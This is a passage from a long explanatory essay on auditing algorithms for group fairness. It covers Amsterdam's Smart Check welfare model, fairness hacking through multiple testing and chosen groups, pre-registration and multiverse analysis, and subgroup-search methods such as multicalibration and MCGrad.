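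European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports sent its tests to officials, who ran them and returned totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this as the first such arrangement the journalists know of. They had to trust the city, but saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers. Officials also could not recreate their original split between training and test data. Their new figures for the corrected model differed from those in the city's own bias report by more than rounding could explain, though the overall findings were much the same. These problems matter more for small gaps, and for the exact size of the parents' result, than for the near-doubling of wrong flags against non-Western applicants.

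### Whether to build it at all

Some critics would have rejected Smart Check whichever groups it protected. From late 2021, the city consulted the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates. Its members persuaded the developers to remove age from the inputs, but in March 2022 they called for an end to the project. They argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that processing everyone's data to find them was disproportionate. De Zwart gave the city similar advice in November 2023, arguing that the model risked automating unequal treatment and that nobody had shown it to be necessary. He suggested building an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

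Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that stopping it meant going back to caseworkers, whose selections were also biased. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why AI systems should meet a higher standard than people. These are fair replies to the demand for certainty, which no selection method could satisfy, but weaker replies to the Participation Council, whose members had long thought the caseworkers discriminatory too. The argument for replacing caseworkers also depended on the model reducing the number of people investigated, which it did not do, according to Lighthouse Reports' figures.

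In *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024) discuss Smart Check and a similar model in Rotterdam. They argue that the choice of inputs and fairness measures is a question of values, and that the general principles of Dutch administrative law are too abstract to guide that choice. They propose that panels publish reasoned judgements on individual cases, which others could then draw on.

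The city has since turned to its caseworkers. In the City of Amsterdam's 2024 letter to the council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink wrote that bias cannot be ruled out because every person has it. He announced a trial that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Random checks show how often each group's cases contain errors, including cases that nobody would have thought to investigate. The city also promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but had postponed it several times by June 2025. Bodaar said that year that the city would not use AI to assess welfare applications again.

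## Choosing groups to hide or invent bias

Amsterdam let journalists test its model on groups that the city had not examined. Most developers choose the groups, run the tests and publish the results themselves, so they can report only the groups for which a model looks fair. A critic with access to the data can report only those for which it looks unfair. Fairness hacking means choosing which groups or metrics to report in order to make a model look fair or unfair. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) models the idea on p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. P-hackers want a significant result, but a developer accused of bias usually wants an insignificant one, so a safeguard against critics inventing bias can help developers hide it.

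### False alarms from testing many attributes

A gap between two groups is statistically significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than 5% of the time. Each test of an unbiased model therefore has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With *n* independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Attributes tested | Chance of at least one false alarm | Expected number of false alarms |
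|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 64% | 1 |
| 134 | 99.9% | 6.7 |

Real attributes overlap, as age and retirement do, which usually lowers the chance of at least one false alarm but doesn't change the expected number of false alarms.

After testing 20 attributes, a critic can invent bias by publishing only the one with a significant gap, and a developer can hide bias by publishing only those without one.

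Meding and Hagendorff simulated 100 people, each with 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes, and an algorithm that was right 75% of the time regardless of a person's attributes. The algorithm still appeared biased on some attributes. If an attribute splits 100 people evenly, the margin of error for a gap in error rates is about 17 percentage points. Around 50 of the 1,000 attributes should show a larger gap by chance.

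The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a gap counts as significant only if chance would produce one at least that large less than 0.25% of the time. As *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) explains, this keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. The guarantee holds even when groups overlap, but the correction is then stricter than it needs to be.

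Meding and Hagendorff also trained a model on a US medical survey to predict patients' use of health care. The survey has 134 yes-or-no attributes. These are the gaps by race, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Measure | Gap | Interval without correction | Interval corrected for 134 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (equal opportunity) | −12.1 | −23.8 to −0.3 | −33.4 to 9.3 |
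| Error rate | −6.4 | −10.1 to −2.7 | −13.1 to 0.4 |
| Selection rate (statistical parity) | −8.4 | −11.8 to −5.0 | −14.6 to −2.2 |

A gap is significant if its interval excludes zero. All three are significant without the correction, but only the gap in selection rates remains so with it. (The paper's prose says that the error rate stays significant, which contradicts its own table.)

The correction doesn't show that the other two gaps are due to chance. It makes sense for someone who searched 134 attributes and found that race stood out, but someone who had good reason to examine race from the start ran only one relevant test and doesn't need to correct for the other 133 attributes.

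### Burying a real gap

The Bonferroni correction makes the threshold for significance stricter as the number of tests grows, so a developer can make a gap lose statistical significance by testing more attributes. The table applies the correction to the 6.4-point gap in error rates.

| Attributes tested | Margin of error | Is the gap significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±3.7 | Yes |
| 10 | ±5.3 | Yes |
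| 50 | ±6.2 | Yes |
| 100 | ±6.6 | No |
| 134 | ±6.7 | No |

The patients and the model's mistakes are the same in every row. A developer who had planned to test 50 attributes could hide the gap by adding 50 irrelevant ones, such as birth month or whether a patient's house number is odd.

This trick works only on borderline gaps. By the same calculation, the 8.4-point gap in selection rates would stay significant even with more than 20,000 attributes. With four times as many patients, the gap in error rates would remain significant with all 134 attributes. Small groups are the easiest to harm in this way because their margins of error are wide.

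A correction less strict than Bonferroni helps only partly. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sorts the gaps by p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. With *m* p-values in order from smallest to largest, it finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th value is at most 0.05 × *k*/*m* and flags the groups with the *k* smallest p-values. This limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged groups, whereas Bonferroni limits the chance of any false alarm.

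If ten of 134 attributes have clear gaps, the tenth needs a p-value below 0.0037, compared with 0.00037 under Bonferroni. If only one has a real gap, the two thresholds are the same, and adding irrelevant attributes can hide the gap just as easily. Critics can also exploit the procedure by testing one doubtful attribute along with nine that have obvious gaps, because the doubtful one then needs a p-value of only 0.05.

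A better protection is to require the developer to show that any gap is small. When a result is insignificant, the data are compatible with no gap but may also be compatible with a very large one. The corrected interval for the true positive rate, for example, includes a gap of 33 points. If the developer had to show that the whole interval lay within five points of zero, adding irrelevant attributes would make this harder, because it widens the interval.

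Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) make a related argument from US law in *D-Hacking*. Plaintiffs have to show that a disparity is not just the result of chance or a particular way of measuring it, so companies that claim their models are fair should face comparable scrutiny. But a fair model would often fail such a test for small groups because there is too little data. That seems acceptable if the developer then reports that the result is uncertain instead of claiming that the model is fair.

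A statistically significant gap can still be too small to matter. With millions of records, a critic can find a significant gap of a tenth of a point, which few people would call discrimination. Meding and Hagendorff therefore recommend counting only gaps that are large enough to matter. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) builds this into the test by comparing each group's gap with a stated tolerance. Its simulations divide 1,000 people into 26 groups and measure both the share of flagged groups that were false alarms and the share of real violations that the test detected. An audit that reports only its protection against false alarms leaves out how often it misses real violations, which is the failure that matters most to a harmed group.

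Developers can also name a few primary groups in advance and correct only for the tests on those groups. If race were one of five primary attributes, the margin for the error rate would be ±4.9 points and the gap would stay significant, however many other attributes the developers examined separately. The results for those other attributes are exploratory. They can reveal an unexpected problem, but developers need to confirm any striking gap on new data.

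If no new data are available, the developer can split the existing data and use one part to find groups and the other to test them, as *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) suggests. If 134 tests of an unbiased model produce seven false alarms in the first part, testing those seven groups again in the second part at the 5% level would produce 0.35 false alarms on average. However, each part contains fewer people than the full data, so some real gaps go undetected.

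### Merging groups and moving cut-offs

Researchers often merge racial categories for convenience, but a developer can do the same thing on purpose. Suppose a hiring model gives these results:

| Applicants | Number | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 500 | 250 | 50% |
| Asian | 300 | 180 | 60% |
| Black | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Asian and Black combined | 500 | 240 | 48% |

A developer can report a gap of two points between white and non-white applicants even though Black applicants are 20 points behind white ones, because the high rate for Asian applicants cancels most of the difference.

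Merging groups can also make bias look more widespread than it is. If the model selected 50% of Asian applicants and 20% of Black ones, the combined rate would be 38%. A critic could then say the model disadvantages non-white applicants in general, even though it treats Asian and white applicants alike.

Both sides have more freedom to choose groups when the attribute is age, because any birthday can serve as a cut-off. Suppose a company lays off 20 of its 200 employees under 40, four of the 100 in their forties and 16 of the 100 aged 50 or over. With a cut-off at 40, which favours the company, both groups have a layoff rate of 10%. With a cut-off at 50, which favours an employee suing for age discrimination, the rate is 16% for the older group and 8% for the younger.

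A US federal appeals court considered such a dispute in 2017. Pittsburgh Glass Works had laid off about 100 salaried employees in March 2009, and several who were over 50 sued. The company argued that employees over 40, all of whom US age-discrimination law protects, had as a group been more likely to keep their jobs. In *Rudolph Karlo, et al v. Pittsburgh Glass Works LLC*, Chief Judge Smith (2017) wrote that the law prohibits discrimination because of age, not because someone is over 40. Including people in their forties whom a policy favours "washes out" the evidence of harm to older employees, so the court allowed the comparison to use 50 as the cutoff.

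The company objected that plaintiffs could "gerrymander" age groups until they found a significant gap. According to the legal blog Schachtman Law, the plaintiffs' expert had found z-scores between 2.15 and 2.46 for employees over 45, 50 and 55. A z-score is the gap divided by its standard error, and a z-score above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The defence wanted a Bonferroni correction for four tests, which would have raised the threshold to 2.50 and left none of the three results significant. The trial court agreed and excluded the evidence, but the appeals court vacated that decision and sent the question back to the trial court.

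The correction was probably too strict here. Everyone over 55 is also over 45, so the tests include many of the same people and are far from independent. It is also harder to cherry-pick similar results at three neighbouring cut-offs than a result at one. Smith's opinion recommends checking whether a finding holds at several cut-offs and whether there is a reason for the chosen one apart from the data. An expert can also avoid cut-offs by using a statistical model that treats age as a continuous number.

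In this case, managers rather than an algorithm chose whom to lay off, and the appeals court did not find that either side had manipulated the age groups. The accusation that the plaintiffs had done so came partly from an interested party, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The business lobby's *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works LLC* (2017) says that it urged the court to reject an attempt to "manufacture" a claim.

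### Correcting only for the group that critics watch

If journalists and regulators look at only one attribute, a developer can correct for that attribute and ignore the rest. The lender that doubled its race gap while closing its sex gap would pass any test that covered just sex. The developer gains a reputation for fairness and some members of the selected group benefit, while the people who lose are in groups that nobody checks.

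Amsterdam also corrected only for the attribute under the most scrutiny. But it had measured the largest gap on that attribute, and its later cooperation with journalists suggests that officials weren't trying to hide anything.

### Choosing the people or the measure

A developer can also keep the groups fixed and choose who is in the test data. Black, Gillis and Hall trained four types of model on mortgage data from Boston, with a correction for sex, using ten random splits into training and test data. Logistic regression was the least fair type, with an average gap in selection rates of 20.1 percentage points, compared with 9.0 to 10.6 for the other three. But on one split its gap was only 6.7 points, the smallest of the four. A developer could make logistic regression look like the fairest type deliberately, by reporting only that split, or accidentally, by running only one.

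Outside audits have similar weaknesses. In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) show that a company can make an unfair model look fair by choosing the audit sample, and that the sample sometimes still passes statistical checks. Supervisors therefore need access to the full data. A company could also change its model after the audit for people outside the sample. In *Fairness Auditing*, Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) find that larger audits reduce the room for such changes but do not eliminate it.

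Choosing the metric is another way to get the preferred answer. In the medical survey, four of 12 metrics indicated bias against white patients and eight indicated bias against Black ones. The best-known dispute over metrics concerns COMPAS, the criminal-risk score. ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were more likely than white people to receive a medium or high score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend whatever their race. Both statements can be true because the recorded reoffending rate was higher for Black defendants. The two sides used the same groups and data but judged the score by different kinds of error.

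### What has actually happened

The simulations and experiments prove that fairness hacking is possible and often easy, but they don't measure how often people do it. Meding and Hagendorff call COMPAS arguably the most famous case of fairness hacking, but cannot assert that ProPublica or Northpointe did it intentionally. Both organizations had reasonable arguments for their metrics.

The reports that employers publish under New York City's law on automated hiring tools are closer to ordinary practice. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 of these audits. They found missing demographic data and groups combined without a clear explanation, and calculated that the missing data could often conceal a violation of a common rule of thumb for discrimination. Auditors interviewed for earlier research had worried that the law left room for cherry-picking.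 These gaps in reporting could hide harm to a group, but they don't show whether an employer or auditor intended to hide anything, since poor records and vague rules would produce the same reports.

None of these cases documents a developer deliberately choosing groups to mislead the public. This is only weak evidence that the practice is rare, because companies seldom publish the analyses they rejected and outsiders usually can't rerun the tests on a private model. A group left out of the results suffers the same harm whether the omission was deliberate or accidental, so the remedies should not depend on proving intent.

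### Committing to the groups in advance

Pre-registration means writing an analysis plan and filing it with a neutral party before seeing the results. A useful plan for a fairness test would specify the attributes, the categories within each, any age cut-offs, the metric, the test data, the correction for multiple tests, and which groups are primary and why. Meding and Hagendorff recommend pre-registration for research, and Black, Gillis and Hall recommend it for developers, who should also document every analysis they run.

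The plan lets a reader see whether the developer dropped an attribute, moved a cut-off or added 50 irrelevant tests. It constrains critics in the same way. If an advocacy group registers a test for bias against disabled applicants and then finds that bias, its evidence is much stronger than if it had searched through 134 attributes.

Preregistration doesn't carry over perfectly from medicine, where researchers usually register a trial before the data exist. A company often has the data already, so it can run every analysis in private, pick the most flattering one and register it as its plan. To prevent this, an auditor could require data collected after registration, or withhold the test data until the company has registered its plan.

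Pre-registration also can't improve a bad plan. A developer who registers a comparison between white and non-white applicants can follow the plan honestly and still miss harm to Black applicants. If the plan is public, readers can at least object to the choice of groups before the results are known.

### Reporting every reasonable choice

Multiverse analysis reports the results under all reasonable choices instead of just one. Psychologists introduced it after many published findings in their field had failed to replicate. The analyst lists the decisions involved and the plausible options for each, then runs the analysis with every combination.

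Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, applied the method to models that use US census data to predict which people on low incomes have public health insurance. They varied only three decisions about how to evaluate a finished model:

- whether to compare each racial group separately or to merge all minorities (two options);
- whether to exclude certain racial groups from the test data (two options);
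- whether to use the full test data or a subset, such as people in Los Angeles or only US citizens (seven options).

This gives 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 evaluations of the same model. The fairness score was the larger of the gaps in true positive rates and in false positive rates, from 0 (equal) to 1. With more than two groups, it was the widest gap between any pair.

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern ran the 28 evaluations on 61,440 models. For 94.51% of the models, the best and worst scores were at least 0.9 apart. One model with a typical spread of scores scored 0.638 when the evaluation used the full data and kept every racial group separate, but scored a perfect 0 in other evaluations. Merging minority groups consistently hid unequal treatment.

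The 94.51% figure probably exaggerates how much real bias an evaluation can hide. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data, or five people in a test set of 50,000. If only one of them has public insurance, that group's true positive rate must be 0% or 100%, and the widest gap between any two groups may be huge by chance. Some of the spread therefore comes from noise in tiny groups, and a critic could exploit that noise by reporting only the separate comparison. Confidence intervals for each group would help to distinguish real bias from noise.

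A multiverse analysis does not show which of the 28 answers is right, and it includes only the options someone chose to test. This one covered only race, so it would not have detected a gap by disability. A developer could also add options that make the model look good, or run all 28 in private and publish the best. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern warn against using the method to search for flattering results and want developers to publish the whole distribution of results.

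The table compares what the two methods can reveal.

| Manipulation | Pre-registration | Multiverse analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting only convenient attributes | Yes, if the plan listed the others | Only if it includes the others |
| Merging a harmed group after seeing the results | Yes | Yes, if one option keeps the group separate |
| Moving an age cut-off after seeing the results | Yes | Yes, if it includes other cut-offs |
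| Adding irrelevant attributes to bury a gap | Yes, if they were not in the plan | Only if it varies the number of tests |
| Correcting only for the group that critics watch | Only if the plan requires results for other groups | Only if it covers other attributes |
| Leaving out an attribute that nobody recorded | No | No |

Developers can combine the methods by registering the list of options before running the multiverse analysis, which makes padding easier to spot. This adds little work if the model is already finished, because the 28 evaluations reuse its predictions without retraining.

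## Searching for harmed groups without naming them first

Pre-registration and multiverse analysis cover only the groups somebody thought to list. An algorithm can instead search the data for the people a model treats worst, which can turn up combinations of attributes that nobody planned to check.

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in each of four subgroups. It approves every white man and every non-white woman, and refuses everyone else.

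| Approved | White | Non-white | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| Women | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Separate audits by sex and by race would both find equal approval rates. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, call this pattern fairness gerrymandering. A developer could create it on purpose, but it can also arise when training equalises results for each attribute separately. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a 2019 follow-up in which common methods, including reweighting, often equalised results for single attributes while leaving substantial gaps between subgroups.

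With two attributes, an auditor can check every combination. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 59,048 subgroups, counting those that leave some attributes unspecified, and eighteen define 387 million. The data needed to estimate the rates for all these subgroups grow only in proportion to the number of attributes, but the time needed to check the subgroups one by one grows exponentially.

### Turning the audit into a search

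Kearns and colleagues score each subgroup by multiplying its size by its gap:

share of the population in the subgroup × |overall selection rate − subgroup's selection rate|

A model passes if no subgroup in a chosen class scores above a set tolerance. White men in the lender example score 0.25 × |0.5 − 1| = 0.125. For false positive rates, the subgroup's size is the share of the population that is in the subgroup and should not be flagged.

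Weighting gaps by group size keeps the audit from flagging chance results in tiny groups. But like the product teams' formula of severity times share of users, it can miss serious harm to small groups. With a tolerance of 0.015, the audit would report a 5-point gap for 40% of the population (0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02) but pass a 60-point gap for 2% (0.60 × 0.02 = 0.012).

To find the worst subgroup without checking them all, the auditor tries to predict the model's decisions from the protected attributes alone. If the decisions are unrelated to those attributes, no rule will beat guessing the most common decision. In the lender example, the rule "approved if a white man" gets 75% of the decisions right, compared with 50% for guessing, so the auditor has found a group, white men, that the lender treats differently. Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing is equivalent to weak agnostic learning,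 which means finding a rule that does somewhat better than chance even if no available rule is perfect.

Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can always solve that problem in polynomial time, even if the subgroups are simple combinations of yes-or-no attributes. The lender example partly shows why. Neither sex nor race alone helps to predict the decision, so a search that adds one attribute at a time finds no pattern until it has added both. With 18 attributes, the combination that reveals the bias might involve six of them.

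Real data are seldom this difficult, so auditors use heuristics such as logistic regression, which often find good rules but are not guaranteed to. If a heuristic finds a subgroup with a large gap, anyone can confirm the gap by counting, but a harmed subgroup may exist even if the heuristic finds none.

Kearns and colleagues correct the model through a game between two algorithms, an auditor and a learner. The auditor finds the subgroup with the largest violation, the learner retrains the model with a penalty for that violation, and they repeat this until the auditor finds no violation above the tolerance. The result is a set of models, and the system picks one at random for each decision. Kearns and colleagues tested the method on data about crime in US communities, with 18 protected attributes. They considered every subgroup that can be defined by a weighted sum of those attributes and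 a cut-off, which gives infinitely many subgroups. As far as the heuristic auditor could detect, the final model had roughly equal false positive rates across all of them, and it still predicted better than a trivial model.

The class can't include every conceivable subgroup, because the people a model gets wrong are themselves a subgroup, and its error rate for them is 100%. Auditors therefore have to restrict the search to groups that a fairly simple rule can describe.

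### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Many models produce a probability, such as a 60% chance of repaying a loan, which a lender then turns into a decision. For these models, an auditor can ask whether the probabilities are right for each group. Let *f(x)* be the prediction for person *x*, let *y* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let *g(x)* be 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. Multiaccuracy requires that

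|E[g(x) (f(x) − y)]| ≤ α for every group g in the class

where E is the average over the whole population and α is the tolerance. The left side equals the group's share of the population times the difference between its average prediction and its actual rate. If a group makes up 20% of applicants, and the model predicts that 60% of them will repay when 70% do, the result is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The idea comes from *Multiaccuracy* (2018) and from Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*.

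Multiaccuracy checks only averages. Suppose a model predicts 20% for half of a group and 80% for the other half, but 50% of each half repay. The average prediction is exactly right and every individual prediction is badly wrong. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced, rules this out by requiring that

|v − P(y = 1 | g(x) = 1, f(x) = v)| ≤ α for every group g and every predicted value v

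Among the group's members predicted to have an 80% chance of repaying, about 80% must actually repay. In practice, developers sort predictions into narrow bands, and the formal definition allows exceptions for a small fraction of each group.

The protection this gives depends on which groups are in the class. Suppose 30% of applicants from a poor neighbourhood repay their loans. A lender that predicts 30% for all of them is perfectly calibrated for the neighbourhood, but it treats the residents who would certainly repay like everyone else there. If the class also contains residents with steady jobs, and 80% of them repay, the lender must predict near 80% for them.

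### Correcting one group at a time

The algorithm that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues propose starts from any set of predictions and adjusts them repeatedly:

1. For each group in the class, collect the members whose predictions fall in the same band.
2. Compare their average prediction with the share who actually had the outcome.
3. If the difference exceeds the tolerance, shift those members' predictions by that amount.
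4. Check every group again, since groups overlap and the shifted people are now in a different band.
5. Stop when no difference exceeds the tolerance.

Suppose a model predicts a 60% chance of repayment for each of 400 applicants, and 240 of them repay, so the prediction is right overall. But 75 of the 100 non-white women in the group repay, so the prediction for them is 15 points too low. That exceeds the tolerance of 4 points, and the algorithm raises their predictions to 75%. Only 165 of the other 300 applicants repay, so their prediction is 5 points too high, and the algorithm lowers it to 55% in the next round. If the lender approves everyone above 70%, all 100 women now get loans that it would previously have refused.

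The process has to end because each correction lowers the mean squared error (the average of the squared differences between prediction and outcome), which can't fall below zero. The women's error falls from 0.21 to 0.1875. This gain in accuracy is the main attraction of multicalibration compared with equalising selection rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a model can satisfy multicalibration with almost no increase in squared error.

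Without structure to exploit, the running time grows in proportion to the number of groups, and the search is as hard in the worst case as Kearns and colleagues' audit. The number of examples sufficient for the guarantee grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but halving the tolerance multiplies that number by about 45.

### MCGrad

The algorithm above still requires someone to write out the class of groups. In *MCGRAD*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) report that engineers at Meta often struggled to do this and had no guidelines. Their method, MCGrad, needs only a list of features, such as age and country, and finds the groups itself.

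MCGrad uses gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees, each reducing the errors left by the earlier ones. The trees receive the features and the original model's prediction, so a branch can isolate, for example, people under 30 in one country whose predictions lie between 20% and 40%, and correct those predictions if they are wrong. Because a correction can create new errors elsewhere, MCGrad feeds the new predictions into another round of trees. It stops when a further round would increase the error on data held back from training. If the first round doesn't help, it leaves the original model unchanged.

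Tax and colleagues tested it on 11 datasets, ranging from a medical survey of about 11,000 people to US census data on 3.2 million. They measured the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration in any group, once across a very large set of automatically generated groups and once across a list of fewer than 15 groups written by earlier researchers. The table gives the average reduction compared with an uncorrected logistic regression.

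| Method | Generated groups | Short list |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% |
| DFMC, a single round of boosted trees | 11.9% | 51% |
| Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm | 1.4% | 36% |
| Isotonic regression, which ignores groups | 9.6% | 16% |

DFMC and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm both received the short list of groups in advance. They did well on those groups and achieved little for the rest, which is good evidence that a hand-written list mainly protects the groups on it. MCGrad did slightly better than DFMC on the listed groups without having seen the list. However, it was the best method for those groups on only five of the 11 datasets, compared with ten for the generated groups.

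Results on individual datasets varied widely around these averages. MCGrad reduced the error by 93% on one of the two largest datasets, but by only 4% on a dataset of 30,000 credit-card customers and 2.8% on the medical survey. There was little miscalibration on the survey to begin with, and miscalibrated groups are also harder to find in small datasets. An employer with a few thousand applicants should not expect the improvement that Meta's researchers got from millions of census records.

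Speed matters to a company that makes predictions while a user waits. With 1,000 groups, MCGrad added about 20 microseconds per prediction, compared with about 5,000 for Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm. Meta now uses MCGrad on hundreds of models. In live experiments, it beat the existing calibration method on 24 of 27 models, and on another platform it reduced prediction error for 88.7% of 120 models. These results measure performance across all users, so they don't show how much any protected group gained.

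MCGrad doesn't entirely remove the choice of groups. The developer no longer decides where to split age or which attributes to combine, which solves many of the problems with cut-offs and merged categories. But if the feature list omits disability, MCGrad can correct errors for disabled people only where other features identify them.

### When group or outcome data are missing

Auditors who have no record of people's race or religion can search through estimates of it, such as the probabilities that US lenders derive from surnames and addresses. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, work out how wrong the result could be. The true error for a group, on the size-weighted scale of the multiaccuracy formula, is at most

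error measured for the estimated group + min(e, √(MSE × e))

where *e* is the share of people whom the estimate puts on the wrong side of the group's boundary and MSE is the model's mean squared error. The same bound holds for multicalibration.

Suppose the estimate is wrong about 4% of people, the model's mean squared error is 0.16, and the measured error is 0.01. The second term is the smaller of 0.04 and √(0.16 × 0.04) = 0.08, so the true error is at most 0.05. For a group that makes up half the population, the average prediction could be off by at most 0.05 / 0.5, or 10 percentage points. For a group that makes up 5%, it could be off by up to 100 points, so the bound is useless. An estimate that placed nobody in that group would still be right about 95% of people.

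Bharti and colleagues also show that correcting a model for the estimated groups can lower this worst case. They tested this on two prediction tasks from US census data and on chest X-rays. The approach requires no assumptions about how estimation errors arise, but it does require knowing how often the estimate is wrong, which means collecting the true attribute for at least some people.

Outcomes can be missing as well. A welfare agency knows for certain that a claim contained an error only if it investigated the claim. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) shows how to check calibration with a sample of confirmed cases, a sample of unchecked ones and the overall rate. Suppose 10% of all claims contain errors, and single parents make 20% of all claims but 30% of the confirmed erroneous ones. Their erroneous claims are then 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% of all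 claims, so 3/20 = 15% of single parents' claims contain errors. A model that predicts 10% for them is 5 percentage points too low.

This method works only if the confirmed cases are a random sample of all erroneous claims. If officials investigated single parents more often than others, single parents will be overrepresented among the confirmed cases, and the calculation will make them look riskier than they are. An expert consulted in Amsterdam warned of such biases in past investigations, so applying the method there could have turned an accurate model into an unfair one.

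### Choosing the next test during the audit

All of these methods assume a large dataset that already contains decisions or predictions. For a system that writes text, an expert may have to judge each answer, which can limit an audit to a few dozen cases. A sensible auditor looks for weak spots, tests more cases there and stops when the problem is clear. Ordinary significance tests aren't valid when used this way, because someone who checks the p-value after every case will eventually find a significant result by chance.

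Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, use a method called testing by betting. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the system's accuracy is below a threshold in whatever subgroup looks suspicious. With a threshold of 80% and a suspected accuracy of 60%, the bets work like this:

| Result of the next case | Money multiplied by |
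|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 |
| Wrong answer | 0.4 / 0.2 = 2 |

If the true accuracy is 80%, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 2 = 1, so the auditor can't expect to gain. If it is higher, the auditor can expect to lose. In either case, the chance of ever turning one unit into 20 is at most 5%, however the auditor chooses the cases and whenever they stop. Seven wrong answers and six right ones would be enough to pass 20, since 2⁷ × 0.75⁶ is about 22.8. The auditor can also switch between subgroups without separately correcting for multiple tests.

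Zhou and colleagues applied this method to a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems or substance use, from clinical notes. They had human judgements for 81 notes in 28 categories. The model matched these judgements 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% in individual categories. The automated auditor had no access to the categories, yet it concentrated on those with low accuracy. Across the experiments, some audits reached a conclusion after only 20 cases. Because the categories were topics rather than groups of patients, the study shows that the method can find where a model is inaccurate, but not that it can find harmed people.

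In simulations with science questions, fixed test plans often passed a model that had a deliberate weakness in chemistry. The statistics were correct, because those plans would not have found the weakness. Passing an audit is therefore weak evidence that a model is free of such weaknesses unless the auditor was good at searching. The method also covers only subgroups above a minimum size, which was 5% of cases in these experiments. Native Americans make up 0.25% of the COMPAS data, far below that minimum.

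An auditor may also face a company that doesn't want to be caught. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) let the auditor choose which people to ask about, but the company reveals only how the model's decisions compare between members of different groups. The auditor can then estimate the widest gap in selection rates without seeing enough to copy the model easily. They tested this on COMPAS with two groups, German credit data with four, and a student dataset.

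In a simulation where the company tried to falsify answers with a probability of 40%, the average error in the estimated gap on COMPAS rose only from 0.019 to 0.021. An audit that first reconstructed the model had no error when the company was honest, but its error rose to 0.074 when the company falsified answers. The guarantee fails if the company falsifies half or more of its answers. The auditor must also choose in advance the single protected attribute that defines the groups. The search adds detail about where the gap is widest. On COMPAS, for example, it singled out non-white people with several previous arrests.

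### What a search can still miss

Every search covers a class of groups that somebody chose. Amsterdam's analysts never examined parenthood, and even a search through every combination of gender, age and nationality would not have identified parents as a harmed group. A search that also used housing and household data might have found many of them under another description, such as tenants of larger flats. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues consider it a strength of multicalibration that the groups need not relate to a protected attribute.

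The search can't find a group, however, if no combination of columns identifies it. Suppose a model treats Muslims worse than Christians. If the data don't record religion and the other columns reveal little about it, the errors will be scattered across thousands of subgroups and look like noise. Nor can any such method find people who are missing from the data, such as those who never applied because they expected a refusal.

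Calibration also doesn't equalise error rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who predicts an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and a 20% chance on each of ten days in another. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. If people cancel plans whenever the chance exceeds 50%, those in the first city cancel on both dry days, a false positive rate of 100%. Nobody in the second city cancels, so the false positive rate there is zero.

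They use the example to argue that unequal error rates are not necessarily a sign of discrimination, since nobody could have known in advance which days would be dry. This is persuasive for rain, but less so for welfare investigations, where a mistake harms the person wrongly flagged and the city can decide how many people to investigate. A multicalibrated model could have completely failed Amsterdam's standard of equal false positive shares. Except in special cases, no model can both be calibrated and have equal error rates, so a developer has to choose between them.

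Multicalibration further takes the recorded outcomes as the truth, so it will reproduce any bias in officials' past judgements very precisely.

### The Bayesian critique

In *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, O'Neill and Costello (2026) argue that methods like multicalibration still leave out too many people. Earlier tests of one leading version, which they call PMC, used at most three attributes, giving between 14 and 28 subgroups. O'Neill and Costello want a model's predictions to fit the evidence for every subgroup in the data. In the census income data, that means 1,376 complete combinations of characteristics and 81,380 broader subgroups.

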